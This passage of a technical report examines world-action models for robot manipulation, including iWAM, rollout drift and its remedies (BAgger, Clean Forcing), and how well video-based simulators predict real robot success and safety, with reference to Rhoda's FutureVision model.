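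*iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Carnegie Mellon, reports the largest gap. The researchers trained models on DROID, a dataset recorded in 564 scenes, and tested them in places that weren't in the data. In simulation, a model that generated the future before acting succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 9.2% for Fast-WAM. On a real robot, the figures were 80.0% and 13.3%. When the task was to put three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three. It sometimes reached for the wrong object, or gave up on the right one after a missed grasp.

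π0.5 reached 65.0% in the same simulated tests without a forecast, so Fast-WAM's failure doesn't mean that every robot needs one. π0.5's robot pretraining probably helped.

Kapoor and colleagues also tried a single pass over random static, much as Zhou and colleagues did. It worked as well as a generated future on altered LIBERO tasks, but succeeded less than 3% of the time on DROID. The earlier example of the two cups helps explain the difference. From pure static, the network's best estimate is a blend of the left and right reaches, which gives the action network no clear choice. LIBERO's demonstrations of a task look much alike, so the average future is close to the real one. DROID's operators behaved in far more varied ways. Kapoor and colleagues found that the squared difference between generated and recorded futures was more than ten times as large on DROID as on LIBERO.

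Another problem is that the action network can learn from mismatched pairs during training. Each sample of static would become a particular video if the model finished denoising it, and that video might show a reach to the left when the recording shows a reach to the right.

iWAM deals with both problems and still makes only one video pass on the robot:

1. Train the video network to jump in one pass from static to a video, or from a video back to the static that would produce it.
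2. For each robot recording, use the backward jump to find the static that matches the real future.
3. Start the forward jump from that static, and train the action network on the numbers inside the video network.
4. On the robot, draw fresh static, make one forward pass and give the resulting numbers to the action network.

The robot never produces a future image, but each sample of static now corresponds to a particular future, such as the reach to the left. iWAM succeeded 93.3% of the time in simulation. On the real robot, a faster version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials (85.0%), compared with 48 for the model that generated the future. That difference could easily be due to chance. The faster version's delay was about a sixth as long.

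Data variety is a good explanation for the conflict with Zhou and colleagues, but it may not be the only one. Simple-WAM's action network trains half the time on real futures with varying amounts of noise, so it gets many examples where the forecast and the actions match. The version that failed on DROID received only random static. Training Simple-WAM on DROID would show which difference matters more.

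### What this means for FutureVision

Unfamiliar conditions explain most of the disagreement. When a robot repeats short tasks in scenes like those in its training data, dropping the forecast lowers scores by about a point. The drop is usually larger in a new place, with few demonstrations, or over several steps. Rhoda's customer jobs fall in between because the work and setting stay the same, but the packaging varies and Rhoda wants to use little data for each job. Keeping some kind of forecast therefore seems sensible.

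The evidence that the robot needs to finish generating the video is much weaker. GlanceWAM did as well with one denoising step as with ten, and Long-WAM got its gains from a predicted future that was still mostly noise. In simulated tests, iWAM succeeded in 116 of 120 trials when it generated the future video and 112 when it didn't, a difference too small to establish an advantage.

But Rhoda has a practical reason to finish the clip. Its separate inverse dynamics model takes in ordinary video, so it can work with any video model that produces good clips. The action networks in Fast-WAM, Long-WAM, GlanceWAM and iWAM depend on numbers inside one video network. If Rhoda adopted that design, it would probably have to retrain the action network whenever it changed the video model. It would also no longer have a finished clip for people to watch.

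A compromise might be to train the translator on real robot video with some noise added, as Long-WAM does, and then stop denoising at the same noise level. At a noise level of 0.9, a small model that relies on the clip would probably miss movements of a few millimetres. A lower level might save several passes and keep enough detail.

GlanceWAM's results also raise the question of whether FutureVision predicts far enough ahead. Half a second of predicted video shows the translator the next stretch of motion, which is all it needs, but may not show where the part should end up. An occasional image from further ahead could show that without lengthening every clip.

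These benchmarks can't show what a factory needs, because most of the differences they measure are between success rates of 60% and 99%. Fine detail in the clip could matter more to a robot that has to improve from 99% to 99.9%. Rhoda could test this by running the bearing job with the denoising stopped at different points and counting how often the robot needs help.

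## Using generated video to inspect and test the robot

People can also watch the finished clip. Rhoda says this lets them see what its robot intends to do, because the robot's actions begin as video. A VLA plans its next second as a list of joint movements. Engineers can animate the arm from that list, but the animation won't show what the model predicts will happen to the cup. The DVA's clip shows the arm and the cup together. The inverse dynamics model derives the robot's commands from that same clip, so the clip isn't just an explanation added afterwards.

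People can use such video in three ways. They can watch the short clip that drives the next movement. They can let the model run on for half a minute with no robot attached, and compare how different versions handle the same starting scene. Or they can have the model generate several futures and choose one as a plan.

### Watching the next half second

A person could not watch the short clip and veto the movement in time. In the earlier timing example, the arm starts following a clip as soon as the clip is ready and finishes a quarter of a second later, which is about how long a person takes to react to something they see. Software could check each clip in time and, for instance, stop the arm if the clip shows the gripper close to a hand, but the check would add to the delay.

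The clips are more useful afterwards, when engineers can compare them with the camera footage to trace a failure.

Half a second of video also shows little about what the robot is trying to do. For example, an arm moving toward a cup looks much the same whether it is about to lift the cup or knock it over.

### Why long rollouts drift

Wooten told Koetsier that the model can predict further ahead by using each prediction as input for the next. Thirty seconds of video would take 60 half-second predictions. The resulting long video is called a rollout.

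If a predicted frame puts the rim of a cup one millimetre too far left while the model is controlling a robot, the mistake doesn't carry over, because the next prediction starts from new camera images that show where the rim really is. In a rollout, the faulty frame becomes part of the history, so the next clip continues from it and adds its own mistake. Researchers call this accumulation of errors drift.

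If every prediction adds one unit of error and nothing removes it, the first clip in a rollout is off by 1, the second by 2 and the sixtieth by 60, for a total of 1,830. If each prediction started from fresh camera images, the total for the same 60 clips would be 60. *Clean Forcing* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes cumulative error that grows with the square of the number of chunks. Real errors can partly cancel out, or grow faster than in this example.

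Drift is often easy to spot because colours become too strong, textures turn smooth and movement dies away. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose video generators often began robot scenes with plausible segments, but over 40 seconds the viewpoint shifted and objects lost their identity. These changes can make it hard to tell whether the robot picked up the right part.

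### BAgger's reversed rollouts

One remedy is the main subject of *BAgger*, the December 2025 paper that Rhoda's Chan co-wrote. Rhoda hasn't said whether FutureVision uses it.

The idea comes from DAgger, a method for training robots and self-driving cars. A learner drives until it strays from its lane, an expert shows how to steer back, and the correction joins the training data. Nobody can do this by hand for video, since a person would have to paint the frames that gradually repair a spoiled picture. But a rollout that starts from real footage gets steadily worse, so the same rollout played backwards gets steadily better. Po and colleagues use this as follows:

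1. Give the model a chunk of real video and have it generate the six chunks that follow.
2. Reverse the result, so that it starts with the most degraded frames and ends with the real ones.
3. Change the caption to say that the video runs in reverse.
4. Train the model to predict the last three chunks from the first four. The model isn't scored on the first four, so it doesn't learn to produce spoiled frames.
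5. Generate new rollouts with the improved model, add them to the collection and train again.

They started with 55,000 clips from Pexels, a stock video site, and each round added 27,000 reversed rollouts. To measure drift, they generated 50-second videos and subtracted the average quality score of the whole video from that of its first fifth, so a larger number means that the video got worse:

| Training | Drop in image quality | Drop in aesthetic score |
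|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Forcing only | 7.34 | 5.12 |
| One round of BAgger | 11.83 | 4.84 |
| Two rounds | 5.92 | 3.79 |
| Three rounds | 3.57 | 3.29 |

All four models had the same amount of training. The first round made image quality drift more, because the model overcorrected and its colours became too weak. After three rounds, the drop in image quality was half its original size. Some drift can still appear in very long videos.

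The method assumes that a reversed video is still reasonable. That works for a person walking, who might walk backwards, but less well for a box falling off a table, since the reversed clip shows it leaping up from the floor. The caption marks such clips as reversed, which should limit the harm, but using them seems riskier for a model that has to learn physics to control a robot than for one that makes short films.

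*Clean Forcing*, published in October 2026, suggests that drift may be easier to fix than this. Wang, Shin and colleagues gave a model the same partly denoised chunk twice, once with a clean history and once with a drifted one, and compared its estimates. About 95% of the difference stayed the same when they changed the random noise. Because the error is regular, a small add-on with 5.9 million parameters could learn to correct it. Drift over 50 seconds fell from 11.3 to 1.65 with no real video in the training data, and to −0.16 with 40 real clips. The researchers compare this with BAgger's 3.57, though the two projects used different prompts and somewhat different starting models.

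Both projects measured how the video looks. A rollout could stay sharp for 50 seconds and still show the robot putting a bearing into a container when the real robot would have missed.

### Does success on video mean success on the robot?

Testing on real robots is slow. Ma and colleagues cite one evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of people's time. If generated trials gave the same answer, a company could test every new version of a model overnight. In June 2025, the humanoid maker 1X proposed starting different policies from identical scenes and comparing the results, which a real laboratory can't do because it can never put every object back in exactly the same place. 1X also proposed building a test set from its robots' past failures.

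It matters which model generates the video. In most published tests, the policy outputs commands, and a separate world model uses them to predict what the cameras would show. The DVA's video model takes no commands as input except the action already under way. If it keeps generating video on its own, it generates both the plan and its predicted consequences, so an overly optimistic version will look better than a more accurate one. Engineers can still learn from such a rollout, for example if it shows the robot starting with the wrong part. To find out whether the part would slip, Rhoda would need a separate simulator.

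Google DeepMind built a simulator from its Veo 2 video generator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team further trained Veo on robot recordings to generate four camera views from a starting image and a series of robot poses. In the simulator, they tested eight versions of a VLA for a two-armed robot in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second video showed the robot succeeding. The team then compared the results with real trials. The whole project used more than 1,600 real trials.

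Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones. But the predictions were too low, which neither of the team's two measures of agreement would show. The first is correlation. The second, mean maximum rank violation, measures how far apart the real success rates are when the simulator puts a pair of policies in the wrong order. If three policies really succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and a simulator predicts 45%, 40% and 35%, the correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0, both perfect scores. An engineer could use those predictions to choose the best of the three policies, but a factory manager could not use them to estimate how often the robot would need help.

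The error can also go in the opposite direction. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks, and both of its world models made the tasks look easier than they were. Developers therefore can't apply the same correction to every simulator.

Later estimates match real results more closely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model built to predict failures as well as successes. Across six policies with 90 trials each, its estimates had a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates. This test was easier than DeepMind's in one respect, because the model replayed commands that the policies had already issued on the real robot, so the policies never had to respond to a generated image. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), three policies ran inside the world model on four tasks. Adding what the paper calls state supervision to the model's training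 raised the average correlation from 0.602 to 0.885. The gains were large for handling test tubes but very small for a Rubik's Cube, where the model already did well without it.

*DreamTrue* (2026) gives the error in percentage points, which is more useful for a factory. A baseline model often showed a completed task after a failed grasp, and its estimated success rates were off by 12.9 points on average. *DreamTrue*'s own model was off by 7.1 points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot. With an error of that size, a factory could distinguish a policy that works half the time from one that works 80% of the time, but not one that works 99% of the time from one that works 99.9%.

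### Sharp pictures and wrong outcomes

*GigaWorld-1*, published in July 2026, examined what makes a simulator reliable. Ma and colleagues collected 324,000 generated video segments from more than 100 teams in a public competition. Each complete attempt consists of 20 to 30 segments, so the collection contains roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts. People scored each attempt from 0 to 3, mainly on whether it ended the same way as the real attempt.

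The researchers then checked which automatic measures agreed with those scores. Keeping objects recognisable from frame to frame was the best sign of a reliable simulator, with a correlation of 0.88. Background steadiness had a negative correlation of −0.45, because a model can keep the background perfectly steady by generating a video in which nothing moves. Simulators also followed the robot's path much better when they received its planned movement as an image lined up with the camera view.

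An experiment by Ma and colleagues bears on Rhoda's use of internet video. They report that adding internet and physics footage to a model's robot recordings gave the best mix, judged by the average of seven measures. But the whole gain came from one measure, pixel stability, and their analysis found that higher scores on it go with worse predictions of the outcome. The average of the other six fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612. So the experiment gives little reason to think that internet video makes a model a better simulator.

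Testing a robot in generated video also requires judging the videos. *WorldGym* (2025) and *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models* (2025) do this with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about what a video shows. These models answer some questions better than others. Ma and colleagues found that a general-purpose model was useless for rating whether contact between robot and object looked physically right. Another model, trained on human scores, gave the same overall score as people for 87.8% of videos.

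### Can rollouts show that a robot is safe?

Generated video allows safety tests in which nobody can get hurt. DeepMind's team edited hazards into pictures of the robot's table and ran the policy in video generated from them. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close it. When the team set up the same scenes with real props, the robot behaved as it had in the videos.

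That is good evidence that rollouts can find unsafe behaviour, but the team doesn't report how many hazards the simulator missed, so we can't tell whether rollouts find most of it. The videos also lasted only eight seconds, contact with small objects was hard to simulate, and in one case an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was holding something else.

A rollout shows what the model predicts, so it is least informative about events the model predicts badly. If the training data includes few examples of a bearing slipping out of a gripper, the rollouts will rarely show one. Running more rollouts doesn't help, because they measure how often the event happens in the simulated factory. By the rule of three, 3,000 rollouts without an unsafe event would show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 1,000 rollouts. But if the model is biased toward favorable outcomes, the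 event will be more common in the real factory.

A simulator validated on some policies may not be accurate for the next one either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that exploits a flaw in the generated video or gets into new situations, which are what safety tests look for.

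The DVA's inverse dynamics model may also fail to reproduce the clip, which can show movements no arm could make. A dangerous rollout is therefore worth investigating carefully on a real robot. A rollout that shows no danger is by itself only weak evidence of safety, especially as the safety certificate on Rhoda's arm covers only the machine.

### Checking the video against the actions

In *EVO-WAM*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether a video and its actions agree. They wanted world-action models to learn new tasks from their own rollouts, without further demonstrations. They used Cosmos 3 and DreamZero, which generate video and actions together, so a video can show a perfect grasp while the commands would make the robot miss.

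In each round, the model generated 2,800 simulated attempts at seven tasks that weren't in its training data. A vision-language model checked whether the robot finished the task in each video. An inverse dynamics model then inferred the robot's actions from the video, and the team discarded the attempt if these differed too much from those originally generated. The attempts that passed both checks became training data for the next round.

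Cosmos 3 started with a success rate of 26.9%. The researchers compared three rules for choosing which attempts to keep:

| An attempt counts if | Success after one round | Success after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The video shows the finished task | 37.9% | 43.7% |
| The video shows it and the actions match the video | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| The video shows it and the actions work in a simulator | 66.4% | 72.7% |

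Judging by the video alone lost more than half of the possible improvement. Comparing the video with the actions recovered most of it, without a simulator of the task. On a real robot, success on three new tasks rose from 6 of 30 attempts to 23 of 30. In one task, the robot had to put two ducks into matching bowls. The vision-language model detected that one generated video put the blue duck in the pink bowl. Another video looked right, but its accompanying actions didn't match it.

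Rhoda couldn't copy this check directly. The DVA already gets its actions from an inverse dynamics model, so using the same model to check them against the video would always show a match. A second inverse dynamics model, trained separately on different recordings, could catch some of the first one's mistakes. Rhoda could also run the commands through a simulator like DeepMind's and see whether the simulated video resembles the original clip.

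Matching actions also don't guarantee good physics, since the video can still show a lucky result.

### Branching into several futures

Wooten also described using rollouts to plan. He told Koetsier that the model, when given a puzzle, could generate a tree of predictions, choose the branch that solves the puzzle and have the robot carry it out. He compared the ordinary loop to acting without thinking and the tree to reasoning. He presented this as something the model can do, but Rhoda has not shown any results.

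It would bring back the search over alternatives that the DVA normally avoids, and that search takes a lot of computation. Suppose a puzzle takes four moves, with three options for each. The full tree has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 clips. If each move lasts five seconds and the model generates video at twice real-time speed, generating the whole tree takes five minutes on one processor. That delay might be acceptable before a long assembly job, but not when the robot is working beside a moving conveyor. Discarding bad branches early would save much of the time.

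A judge also has to decide which branch succeeded, and a larger tree gives it more chances to be wrong. If each of the 81 complete plans independently had a 2% chance of showing a false success, such as one piece passing through another, there would be about an 80% chance of at least one false success. A judge that checks only whether the puzzle is finished could pick that plan.

Puzzles are a sensible place to start because the pieces stay where the robot puts them and luck has little effect on the result. The robot could also replan after each move, as a model predictive controller does, so a piece that didn't fit would waste only one move.
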